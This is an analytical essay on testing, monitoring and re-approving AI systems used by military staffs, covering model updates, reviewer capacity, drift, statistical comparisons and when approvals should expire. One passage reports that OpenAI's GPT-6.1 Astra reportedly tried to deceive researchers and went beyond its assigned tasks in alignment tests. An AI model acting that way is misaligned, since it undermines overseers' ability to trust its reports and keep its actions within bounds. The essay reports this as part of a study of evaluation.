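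The brigade could have its analysts list the units in ten of the day's reports before they open the draft. That would take some of their 30 minutes, and an uplift study could show whether it was worth the time.

### How a better model can make a worse team

Users learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes and watch for them. A new version can make fewer mistakes but of different kinds, as in this illustrative case.

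Suppose the brigade's old version makes 40 errors in 1,000 entries, mostly misspellings and duplicates. The analysts know what to look for and catch 90 per cent of them, so four reach the commander. The new version makes 20 errors. Five are of the familiar kinds, and the analysts again catch 90 per cent. In the other 15, the model has replaced an unfamiliar unit's name with a better-known one. These entries look correct, and the analysts catch only 30 per cent of them. On average, 11 errors now reach the commander (0.5 of the familiar kinds and 10.5 of the new kind), nearly three times as many as before, even though the model makes half as many.

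The new version would match the old one if the analysts caught about 77 per cent of the unfamiliar errors. The brigade might reach that rate by showing the analysts examples before the change, or by having the screen highlight any name that differs from the one in the report. If the brigade tested the new model without the analysts, it would not find out that either measure was necessary.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2019 in experiments where people learned when they could rely on an AI adviser. An update that made the adviser more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust it. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the brigade's 15 unfamiliar errors are all on entries the old version handled correctly, compatibility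 is 945 out of 960, or 98.4 per cent. Even with a score that high, the update can cause serious problems if users seldom catch the new errors.

Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers could train a new version to avoid errors the old one didn't make, though this usually made it somewhat less accurate. In 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models and reduced the number of newly wrong answers by up to 40 per cent. Both methods require access to the model's training. A brigade that buys a finished product has to prepare its users instead, or keep the old version for as long as the vendor supports it.

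### What a human reviewer needs

Keeping a human in the loop makes a military AI system more reliable only if that person catches errors. Officials often promise this safeguard in answer to doubts about military AI, as General Claude did after DASH 2. To catch errors, the reviewer needs enough time, independent information, relevant skill and the authority to say no, all of which testers can measure.

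Reviewers may not have time to check everything a model produces. In DASH 2, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds an option, one person would need more than 50 hours to review one tool's output. The tools ranked their options, so a crew could review just the top few, but testers would then need to check that the best options come first. Even two brigade analysts who split 100 entries between them have only 36 seconds for each if they must finish in half an hour. To find out how long a review should take, testers can give reviewers drafts with planted errors under different time limits and see at what point they start to miss more of the errors.

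A fast campaign does not by itself prove that reviews were superficial. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, which a large headquarters could manage in a day with about 21 people working at any given time.

More time does not help a reviewer who sees only the same faulty data the system used. Someone who checked the school in Minab against the same outdated map would have found nothing wrong. Testers can plant errors in the source data as well as in the draft, give half the reviewers a second source, such as a recent photograph, and compare how many errors each group finds.

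Reviewers also have to know the subject. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. A tool that proposes a Navy ship or a satellite may give him an option he would not have considered, but he may not notice if that option is bad. To measure skill, testers can ask reviewers to judge a set of plans without seeing the software's recommendation, then compare their answers with those of specialists in each kind of equipment.

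A reviewer's authority is easiest to measure in an exercise. Testers insert a bad recommendation while the commander is pressing for a quick decision, then record whether the reviewer rejects it, whether anyone overrules the rejection and how long it takes to stop the action. Records from daily use also help, but a low rejection rate may mean either that the system is very good or that reviewers have stopped checking its recommendations. Testers can plant errors to find out which.

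The reviewer's job also changes as software takes over more of the work. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human "in the loop" helps to create the decision, whereas a human "on the loop" makes only some final decisions while the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations. A crew that passed a test while drafting plans with a tool should take another test before it starts choosing from a list of plans the tool has produced.

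### What happens to people's skills

People who seldom do a task by hand may lose the ability to do it or to check someone else's work. As introduced by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, the U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act, would require the Secretary of Defense to begin assessing this risk by August 2027. Researchers would have to measure people's performance before they use AI, while they use it routinely and after they lose access to it, as well as how long they take to recover their original skill. The bill would allow controlled experiments but not require them.

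The findings on long-term skill loss would be due three years after the bill became law, by which time vendors might have replaced their models a dozen times. These replacements matter less for measuring skill loss than for testing accuracy, because skills probably fade from lack of practice whichever version people use. But people may do less of the work themselves when a model is more capable, so results from early models could underestimate the loss.

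Without waiting for Congress, a brigade could have its analysts compile the summary by hand one day a month and record their time and errors. That would keep them in practice for when the network fails. It would also protect later uplift studies, because if analysts get worse at working by hand, each new model will seem to offer a bigger advantage even if it is no better than the last.

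## Why an assessment goes out of date

Five kinds of change can make a test result out of date. The vendor may release a new model, or alter the old one without renaming it. Somebody may change another part of the system. The world may change, sometimes because of what an enemy does. The test may stop working because its answers have leaked or because it has become too easy for current models. Part of the old evidence is usually still valid, so a headquarters that knows what has changed may not have to repeat the whole assessment.

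### A new model

The best evidence on how well test results carry over from one model to the next comes from a study of bias in business decisions. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini first tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to access it, so Facchini tested their successors.

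Both old and new models gave more money to founders from elite universities in all 16 runs. But the size of the advantage changed, and with DeepSeek's models it shifted from larger amounts towards more frequent funding. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and when it funded them, it gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. Testers who measured only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias had gone.

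A weakness that every current model shares will probably appear in the next one, though perhaps to a different degree. For example, every model in the main MA-Bench comparison did worst on findings it had to infer, so a new model will probably do the same. The brigade can reuse its answer key, error limits and handmade lists to test a new model, but the old score applies only to the model that was tested.

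### A change behind the same name

The fourth of Facchini's original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in 2026 under a name that includes its release date and is supposed to identify a fixed version. But when Facchini sent it the same prompts as the year before, the advantage for elite universities was about a fifth smaller, and a preference for founders with French names had disappeared. A third run five weeks later closely matched the second, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

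The evidence for any single effect is weaker, because only the overall pattern passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini's 2025 records also do not confirm which model answered, and the answers alone are not enough to tell whether OpenAI changed the model itself or only how it ran the model.

A larger change occurred behind "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can point at a newer version at any time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in October 2025 with 14 long conversations in which a simulated user explored conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience, and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's from August. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreeing. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin.

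After an unannounced change, the brigade can keep its test materials, as it can with a new model, but nothing warns it that the old score no longer applies. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed the promised period in both cases that could be checked. Even an announced change is easy to overlook. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and from 8 October it answered requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An office that missed the notice would have been using a different model under the old name. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids this problem, and a military contract could require the vendor to keep a version fixed.

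### A change to the surrounding system

Kirgis and colleagues also compared what OpenAI describes as the same model on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets programs send requests directly. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website, though the difference was smaller. The study covered only 56 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the reversal suggests that testers cannot use one fixed correction to convert API results into website results.

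The surrounding system also affects how much work people get done. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Claude at home and says they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and some of the gap may come from differences between the models.

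How much of the evidence still holds depends on which part of the process changes. If the brigade redesigns the screen on which analysts check the model's draft, the draft is as accurate as before, and the brigade only has to measure the analysts' checking again. If it rewrites the model's instructions, both the draft and everything the analysts do with it may change.

### A change in the world or the enemy

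Suppose the brigade's system gets 99 per cent of unit names right in typed reports and 90 per cent in radio transcripts, and four-fifths of the names come from typed reports. Its overall accuracy is 97.2 per cent. Then the enemy damages the data network, and three-fifths of the names start to arrive by radio. Accuracy falls to 93.6 per cent, although the system has not changed. The brigade can calculate the new figure without another test if it kept separate results for typed reports and radio transcripts, and if the transcripts are no worse than before.

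Old test results are much less useful if the enemy does something the testers never tried, such as broadcasting false unit names on the brigade's frequencies. An enemy who finds a weakness will also try to trigger it more often, so even an average that was accurate when measured may be too optimistic. Sometimes the system's data isn't updated when the world changes, as with the maps of the school in Minab.

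### A test that has leaked or become too easy

If the brigade's archived reports and answer key end up in a later model's training data, that model's correct answers are weak evidence of ability because it may have memorized them. Its wrong answers still reveal weaknesses, since it got them wrong even after training on the answer key. Scores from before the leak remain valid.

METR's time horizons show how a test can become too easy. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt every task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. A model's horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, so it measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run unattended.

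To locate that point precisely, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. By March 2026 the best models failed very few of its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had added longer tasks in January, but it had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). It later warned that any result above 16 hours from this set was unreliable.

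The results for weaker models remained sound because the set still contained many tasks they could not do. For the strongest models, the set could still establish a minimum level of ability, but could no longer measure how far they exceeded it.

### How quickly "unfit" goes out of date

A regression can make a system unfit after it has passed its test, and a more capable model can make a verdict of "unfit" out of date. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered that forecast much too low.

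In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled about every seven months. At the newer rate, the longest horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a test that lasts *t* months:

| Length of the test | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times |
| One year | 10 times |

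If a headquarters takes a year to conclude that a model can't handle long software tasks, the best models available by then may handle tasks ten times as long. At the older rate of growth, they would have handled tasks 3.3 times as long.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more certain than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

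A more capable model makes a verdict of "unfit" obsolete only if the earlier system was judged unfit for lack of ability. If a system failed because its maps were out of date or its reviewers had too little time, a better model would probably fail too. If testers rejected it because they had run too few trials to rule out a rare error, they would still need to run more.

An outdated refusal is also harder to notice than an outdated approval. If the brigade keeps using a system that has become worse, somebody may spot the mistakes in its summaries. If the brigade has banned the system, its staff produce no results that could show the ban is unnecessary. A refusal should therefore include a date on which the brigade will reassess the system.

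### Why a time horizon is no measure of military reliability

A model's time horizon at 50 per cent success, the length of task it completes half the time, is useful for following progress. But no commander would accept a daily summary that was wrong every other day, and at 99 per cent success the best models' horizon is probably only minutes.

The tasks are also unlike most staff work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic checks. It expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

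METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, and the models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Assessing an enemy's intentions probably has more in common with those tasks than with fixing a computer program.

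Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam used extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements. Even if the ratios are ten times too large, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times as long as the tasks those companies could hand over to a model.

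Task length is the wrong measure for many military tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, the brigade's list is mostly a very short task done 100 times a day. The brigade needs to know whether the system gets one name in 100 wrong or one in 1,000, which it can't learn from a longer time horizon.

### "Newer models are better, so the old approval still holds"

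This argument holds only if the new model is better overall, better at the particular task, and no worse on the errors that do the most harm. It must also work at least as well with the rest of the system, under conditions that the old approval still covers.

Newer models are usually better overall, but a more capable model can behave worse. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves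 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This shows only that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard, not that it behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. A headquarters that looked only at ability would still have considered it an upgrade. OpenAI caught the problem because it was looking for it, and no vendor is likely to look for problems specific to the brigade, such as the model confusing two units with similar names.

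A model can also get worse at one task while improving overall. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Over the same period, GPT-4 improved on questions that required combining several facts.

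The June version of GPT-4 classified almost every number as not prime. It scored about 50% because half of the numbers were not prime. On a list without any primes, it would have scored nearly 100%, so a test with too narrow a mix of cases can make a regression look like an improvement.

These models are long obsolete, but the drop was far too large to be ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. None of the studies of changing models that it reviews, including those by Chen and Kirgis, specifies how small a change its method could detect, so a study that finds no regression may have missed a small one.

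GPT-4's accuracy fell mostly because the model stopped following an instruction to reason step by step. In March, Chen and colleagues found that this instruction raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent. By June, the average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four, and accuracy was about 51 per cent with or without the instruction. The brigade might likewise spend weeks refining instructions for one model and find that they do not improve the next model's answers.

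A model that makes fewer errors on the brigade's own task may still do more harm if its errors are more serious or of a kind the analysts have not learned to catch.

The old approval may already have expired for another reason, such as a move to a new sector. Even a model that is better in every way would not yet have been tested in the new conditions.

The argument gives the brigade a good reason to expect improvement and to try the new model soon. But the risk that at least one release will be worse at the task grows with the number of releases. If each new version has a 90 per cent chance of being at least as good at the task as the one before, the chance that this holds for four releases in a row is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴).

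### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Claude from all its classified systems because of a contract dispute with Anthropic, not a test result. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* (Novak, 2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

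On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's AI was about 90 per cent complete, that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

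Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because any vendor might fall behind. He told the reporters that the industry leader changes every month, "maybe every week". This is a good argument for keeping several models available, but not for switching whenever the lead changes. A task needs a model that meets its standard, not necessarily the leading one, and a system that passed in March does not become unfit because a rival improves in April. Each additional model also needs its own evidence that it is fit for the task.

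According to Vincent, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, was relaying the users' impressions. He did not specify which versions they had compared, so they may have been judging a new ChatGPT against an old Claude. Speed matters for some missions and is easy to measure, but neither speed nor popularity shows that a model's answers are correct.

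A replacement for Claude in Maven would have to do the same job at least as well, whether that was ranking targets or only relaying what other modules had found. It would also have to work properly with Maven's other software, without making more of the most serious mistakes or refusing more legitimate requests than Claude did. Reviewers would have to catch its mistakes at least as often as they caught Claude's.

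All these comparisons require a record of how well Claude performed. If the Pentagon never made one, it has to assess each replacement from the beginning. The 18th Airborne Corps exercises do not help, because they took place before Maven had a language model. The opening strikes on Iran provided experience with Claude, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies to ChatGPT or Grok.

Almost nothing is publicly known about such a comparison beyond the report that the Pentagon was testing replacements in June. No results appear to be public, and Michael's remarks to reporters do not describe a side-by-side test. The Pentagon may have good classified results. But "no operational impact" could mean only that the software kept running and nobody complained. That would also be true if the new models left out slightly more than Claude did and nobody noticed.

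## Reassessing a changed model and checking it in use

A headquarters that has kept its test items, answer key and old results can compare a new model directly with the one it replaces. The two will usually differ on only a small share of items, so experts can spend their time on those. Once the new model is in use, the headquarters has to keep checking it, because conditions change and the vendor may alter the model without notice.

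### A procedure for reassessment

The brigade could use this procedure for its daily summary. Programs can do most of the running and counting, but people have to judge how serious each error is.

| Step | What a program can do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Request the model by its exact release name and log which one answered | Negotiate a contract that keeps the version available |
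| Record the system | Save the instructions, settings, data sources and software versions | Note who checks the output, and how |
| Classify the change | List every difference from the last approved record | Decide which old results still apply |
| Run the standing test set | Run both versions and score the simple items | Score the items that require judgment |
| Read every regression | Pick out and group the newly wrong answers | Judge how serious each one is and look for causes |
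| Run both versions on live work | Send each report to both and highlight the differences | Decide which version is right |
| Release in stages | Switch chosen units over, and back if necessary | Decide when to start the next stage |
| Monitor | Draw random samples, count errors and raise an alarm | Audit the samples |
| Apply the triggers | Suspend the system when errors pass a limit | Set the limits beforehand and decide when use may resume |

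Memorandum 11 bars vendors from changing a model without government approval, but the brigade still needs a way to notice if one does. It could run the model on the same 50 archived reports every morning and compare the resulting lists with stored ones. Suppose two of the 50 lists usually differ by chance. If 15 differ one morning, something has probably changed.

The record should be detailed enough for another team to rebuild the system. A subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the Pentagon's central AI office keep a registry of version history, performance and security status. The registry would cover only platforms that many parts of the department share, so the brigade would still have to record its own instructions and unit lists.

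How much to retest depends on the change. If only the screen has been redesigned, testers only need to retest how well analysts check the answers. If the instructions or the model are new, they need to run the whole test set. If the brigade updates its list of unit names, testers can start with the test entries that involve those units and add a random sample of others to check for side effects. If nobody can explain why the answers have changed, the brigade should treat the system as if it had a new model.

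Someone in the unit has to be responsible for this work. In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat*, Levinson (2025), a Space Force officer who used to run technology companies, proposes that every small team appoint a "quality assurance sentinel". This person should be an expert in the team's subject, but not necessarily in algorithms. The sentinel would keep 20 to 50 test samples for each use case and rerun them whenever the model or its instructions change. They would also brief the team weekly and save every version of the instructions so that the team can go back to an earlier one.

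A unit could start this with a spreadsheet, but 50 samples can catch only large problems. If a new version fails on 3 per cent of cases that the old one handled, it has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 samples and a 78 per cent chance of failing at least one of 50. Levinson would also have the sentinel approve every output that goes into a briefing. That could create a bottleneck, and the same person would both manage the instructions and judge the results.

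Security testing may be easier to automate. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army opened a platform in October to speed up accrediting vendors' software, and plans to use frontier models in its security tests. This could get a new version to the brigade sooner, but the security tests would not show whether the version reads field reports correctly.

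### Comparing two versions on the same items

Suppose the brigade runs 600 names from archived reports through both versions. The new version corrects 30 of the old version's errors but gets 18 names wrong that the old one got right. The net gain is 12 names, or two percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether a gain like this could easily be due to chance. It uses only the items on which the versions differ. If the two were equally good, each of those 48 items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

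(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

Two equally good versions would produce a statistic of 3.0 or more about 8 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.08). The conventional threshold is 5 per cent, so the brigade has some evidence of an improvement but can't rule out chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference runs from 0.3 points worse to 4.3 points better. If the testers had given each version a different set of 600 names, and the versions had scored 90 and 92 per cent, the interval would have run from 1.2 points worse to 5.2 points better.

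If the brigade has to switch because the vendor is retiring the old version, it mainly needs to know that the new one isn't much worse, and may not need proof that it's better. Suppose it decided before the test that it could accept a loss of one point. The bottom of the interval is a loss of 0.3 points, so the new version passes on overall accuracy. Showing a true two-point gain is much harder. If the versions disagreed at the same rate, the brigade would need about 1,570 names for a four-in-five chance of a result below the 5 per cent threshold.

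Some of the 48 differences may be due to chance rather than the new version. Chen and colleagues found chance variation of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent when they repeated questions. At those rates, 17 to 42 of the 600 names would get a different answer even without a change of version. The brigade should run the old version twice to measure this variation, then run each disputed name several more times on both versions. If the old version gets a name right in all ten runs and the new version in only one of ten, the new version has regressed on that name.

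McNemar's test also treats the 48 differences as independent, although errors on names from the same day's reports tend to occur together. If the 600 names came from 30 days, 20 from each, and differences on the same day had a correlation of 0.05, the statistic would fall to about 1.5. Two equally good versions would produce a statistic at least that large about 21 per cent of the time.

### Reading the 18 new failures

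The test weights all errors equally, but the brigade's scale penalizes some more than others. Suppose the 30 errors the new version fixed were 28 misspellings and two duplicates, worth 38 penalty points on that scale. Suppose also that its 18 new errors were 14 misspellings, three missed units and a friendly patrol listed as hostile, worth 174 points. The new version would get 12 more names right, but its draft would incur 136 more penalty points.

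The brigade's limits apply to the list after the analysts check it, so testers also have to ask which new errors the analysts would catch. A program that blocks hostile labels on known friendly units would stop the error about the patrol, but the analysts could easily overlook the three missing units.

An expert should look for a common cause of the errors. If all three missed units were in reports that contained a table, the new version may be bad at reading tables, and testers should write 50 more items with tables to find out. The brigade might then add an instruction about tables. It would have to rerun the whole test set, because the instruction could cause errors elsewhere. It would also have to test the fix on tables that nobody used when writing the instruction.

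Reading 18 failures at ten minutes each takes three hours. A language model can group them and suggest causes, but an expert should check its suggestions against the original reports. The expert should also read a sample of the items whose results did not change. Both model versions may have answered some of these incorrectly, and the answer key may be wrong on others.

### Trying the new version on live work

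Archived reports cannot include new units or the enemy's latest tricks, so the brigade could send each day's reports to both versions for two weeks while the analysts use only the old version's draft. If the versions disagree on 8 per cent of names, testers have to settle about eight disagreements a day. They should also check a random sample of the names on which the versions agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

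This trial doesn't test how analysts will use the new draft, so the next stage is real use in one brigade. Suppose the new version makes a serious error once in 500 entries. At 100 entries a day, the chance of at least one such error in two weeks is 94 per cent, though somebody still has to notice it. If 100 brigades had switched to the new version on the same day, they would have had about 20 such errors a day between them.

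A small first stage is much less likely to reveal rarer errors. If the version makes an error once in 10,000 entries, the chance of seeing one in the same two weeks is 13 per cent. Each later stage should therefore add new conditions as well as more users, for example a brigade that gets most of its reports by radio and another that works with a partner army. If the version goes first to the quietest units, its success there will be little evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

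Staged release is safe only if units can return to the old version, so the brigade should keep that version running and practise switching back before it needs to. If the vendor has already retired the old version, the brigade has to go back to compiling the list by hand, which is another reason for the analysts to practise doing so once a month.

### Monitoring and alarms

Once the system is in regular use, auditors can check a random sample of its output. Suppose they check 200 entries a week and raise an alarm if they find six or more errors. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, they will find two errors in an average week and raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate rises to 3 per cent, they have about a 55 per cent chance of catching it in a given week and about an 80 per cent chance within two weeks.

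Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the error rate only doubles to 2 per cent, the alarm goes off in about 21 per cent of weeks. Over four weeks, auditors have a 62 per cent chance of at least one alarm, and a 6 per cent chance of a false one if nothing has changed. If they instead count the errors over all four weeks and raise the alarm at 14 in 800 entries, they have a 73 per cent chance of catching the doubling and a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm. The brigade could use both rules, one for sudden failures and one for slow decline, though it would have more false alarms than with either alone.

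Auditing 200 names takes under two hours at half a minute each. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each output, as with a summary of enemy intentions, checking 200 takes 33 hours. Auditors should take names from every day of the week, because one confusing battle could produce six errors. They should sample both the model's draft and the finished list, because if they checked only the finished list, they could miss a decline in the model's performance for as long as the analysts kept correcting its errors.

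The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes "model drift" as a decline in performance over time. If the model is frozen, the numbers that make it up do not change, so something else must have caused the decline. A rising error rate alone does not show the cause, but comparing the live audit with the standing test set helps narrow it down.

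| Standing test set | Live audit of drafts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, its instructions or its settings have changed |
| Unchanged | Worse | The incoming reports have changed, or a data source that the test does not use is out of date |
| Worse | Unchanged | The change affects cases that are rare in current operations |

The brigade should decide in advance what will trigger each response. After six errors in a week, it might have to rerun the test set within a day. If a finished summary lists a friendly unit as hostile, it might suspend the system at once. A trigger can also be based on the conditions of use, such as radio transcripts supplying more than 40 per cent of names. A commander in the middle of an operation will have good reasons to keep a familiar tool, and a limit written beforehand makes it harder to dismiss a week of poor results.

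### When nobody knows the right answer

Auditors can check the brigade's list against the reports, but the reports may be wrong. The problem is worse for a system that nominates targets, because people may never find out what was in a building or truck.

Suppose such a system nominates 100 targets and forces strike 60 of them. Later photographs show what 30 of those were, and 27 were military. The system was right in 90 per cent of the verified cases, but the other 70 nominations remain unverified, so the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 27 to 97 per cent. The 30 verified cases are not a random sample either. A vehicle on open ground in clear weather is easier to photograph afterwards, and was probably easier for the system to identify. Targets that the system missed may leave no record.

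A small random sample would be better evidence. The headquarters could choose 20 nominations at random before any strike, including some it does not plan to attack, and send a drone or an analyst to check whether each one is correct. If 18 were correct, the estimate would again be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. A similar sample of objects that the system ignored would show how much it misses. Both samples use scarce reconnaissance, and some cases will remain unresolved even after a thorough check.

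Testers can track some warning signs without knowing the correct answers: how often the system refuses a request, how often two models disagree, how often users edit the output, and whether the incoming reports are getting longer or coming from different sources. These signs can prompt an investigation, but they cannot show whether the output is accurate. Two models may agree because they make the same mistake, and users may edit less because they have stopped checking.

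Testers can also add cases with known answers to a copy of the live reports. Adding them to the live reports themselves would be dangerous, because a commander might respond to an enemy unit that testers made up.

Sometimes a headquarters learns the correct answer months later, from a prisoner, a captured document or a visit to the site. It can use that answer only if it kept the model's inputs and outputs and recorded which version produced them. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model, but the headquarters can still use the case to test later models.

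### Keeping the test set secret and current

A standing test set can lose its value even if nobody publishes it. Suppose the brigade tries 20 equally good wordings of its instructions on the same 600 names, and for any two wordings, one is right and the other wrong on 8 per cent of the names. The highest-scoring wording will score about 1.5 points above its true accuracy by luck alone, which is most of the size of the two-point gain in the earlier comparison. The brigade should therefore write its instructions using one set of items and make the final decision using another, which the people who write the instructions never see.

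Evaluators could replace a quarter of the test items every three months with recent reports. They should also run the old model on the new items, because a harder batch could otherwise make the new model look worse than it is. They should keep some old items, especially those that exposed serious errors, in case those errors return.

A unit that tests a model through a vendor's online service reveals its questions to the vendor every time it runs the test. The unit can withhold the answer key, and its contract can forbid the vendor from storing the questions or training on them.

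Central organisations can keep larger secret test sets than a brigade can. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, announced its AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Grades on unreleased data are less likely to reflect memorised answers. They will help a brigade choose which models to try, but the brigade still has to test the model it chooses with its own reports and analysts.

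The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, wants the Pentagon's AI office to run a central repository that tracks results from one version of a model to the next. Vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before winning a contract, and testing would continue after deployment. The proposal would add $10 million to the testing budget. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to have a standard framework for assessing the models it uses.

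A repository would save a lot of duplicated work. If one central test shows that a new release is bad at reading tables, a hundred brigades can learn this without running the test themselves. But the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that there is no consensus on how often to retest, and asks the Pentagon to study how the schedule should vary with risk.

A headquarters can set the interval between audits by estimating how much harm a fault could do before somebody finds it. If the brigade's error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, its drafts contain about 14 extra errors a week. The weekly alarm takes 1.8 weeks on average to detect a rise of that size, by which time there have been about 25 extra errors. A headquarters that processes ten times as many names would have about 250 over the same period, so it should audit more often, as should one whose errors are more serious.

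### When an approval should end

An approval can expire on a fixed date or lapse when something changes. Each rule covers cases that the other misses.

Suppose an approval lasts six months and the vendor replaces the model after three. If the approval ends only on its expiry date, the brigade uses an untested model for the last three months. If the approval also lapses when something changes, the brigade has to retest at once, but it can do so only if it knows about the change. It may never notice that the vendor has altered the model behind the same name, or that the enemy has slowly changed its tactics. A fixed date for retesting limits how long such a change can go unexamined. It also gives a rejected system another chance to pass.

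According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, authorizations under a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 would expire three years after the bill became law unless the Secretary of Defense renewed them and certified compliance. That limit may suit a decision about whether to allow a kind of weapon, but vendors might release a dozen models in three years. The date would also be the same for every authorization, so one granted in the third year could expire within months.

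The House draft would combine both rules for AI that supports decisions on the use of force. It would require the Pentagon to set timelines for re-evaluating approved systems and to establish procedures for fielding them quickly after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". The Pentagon would have to decide which changes are material, and staff who want to avoid a long test will be tempted to call a change minor.

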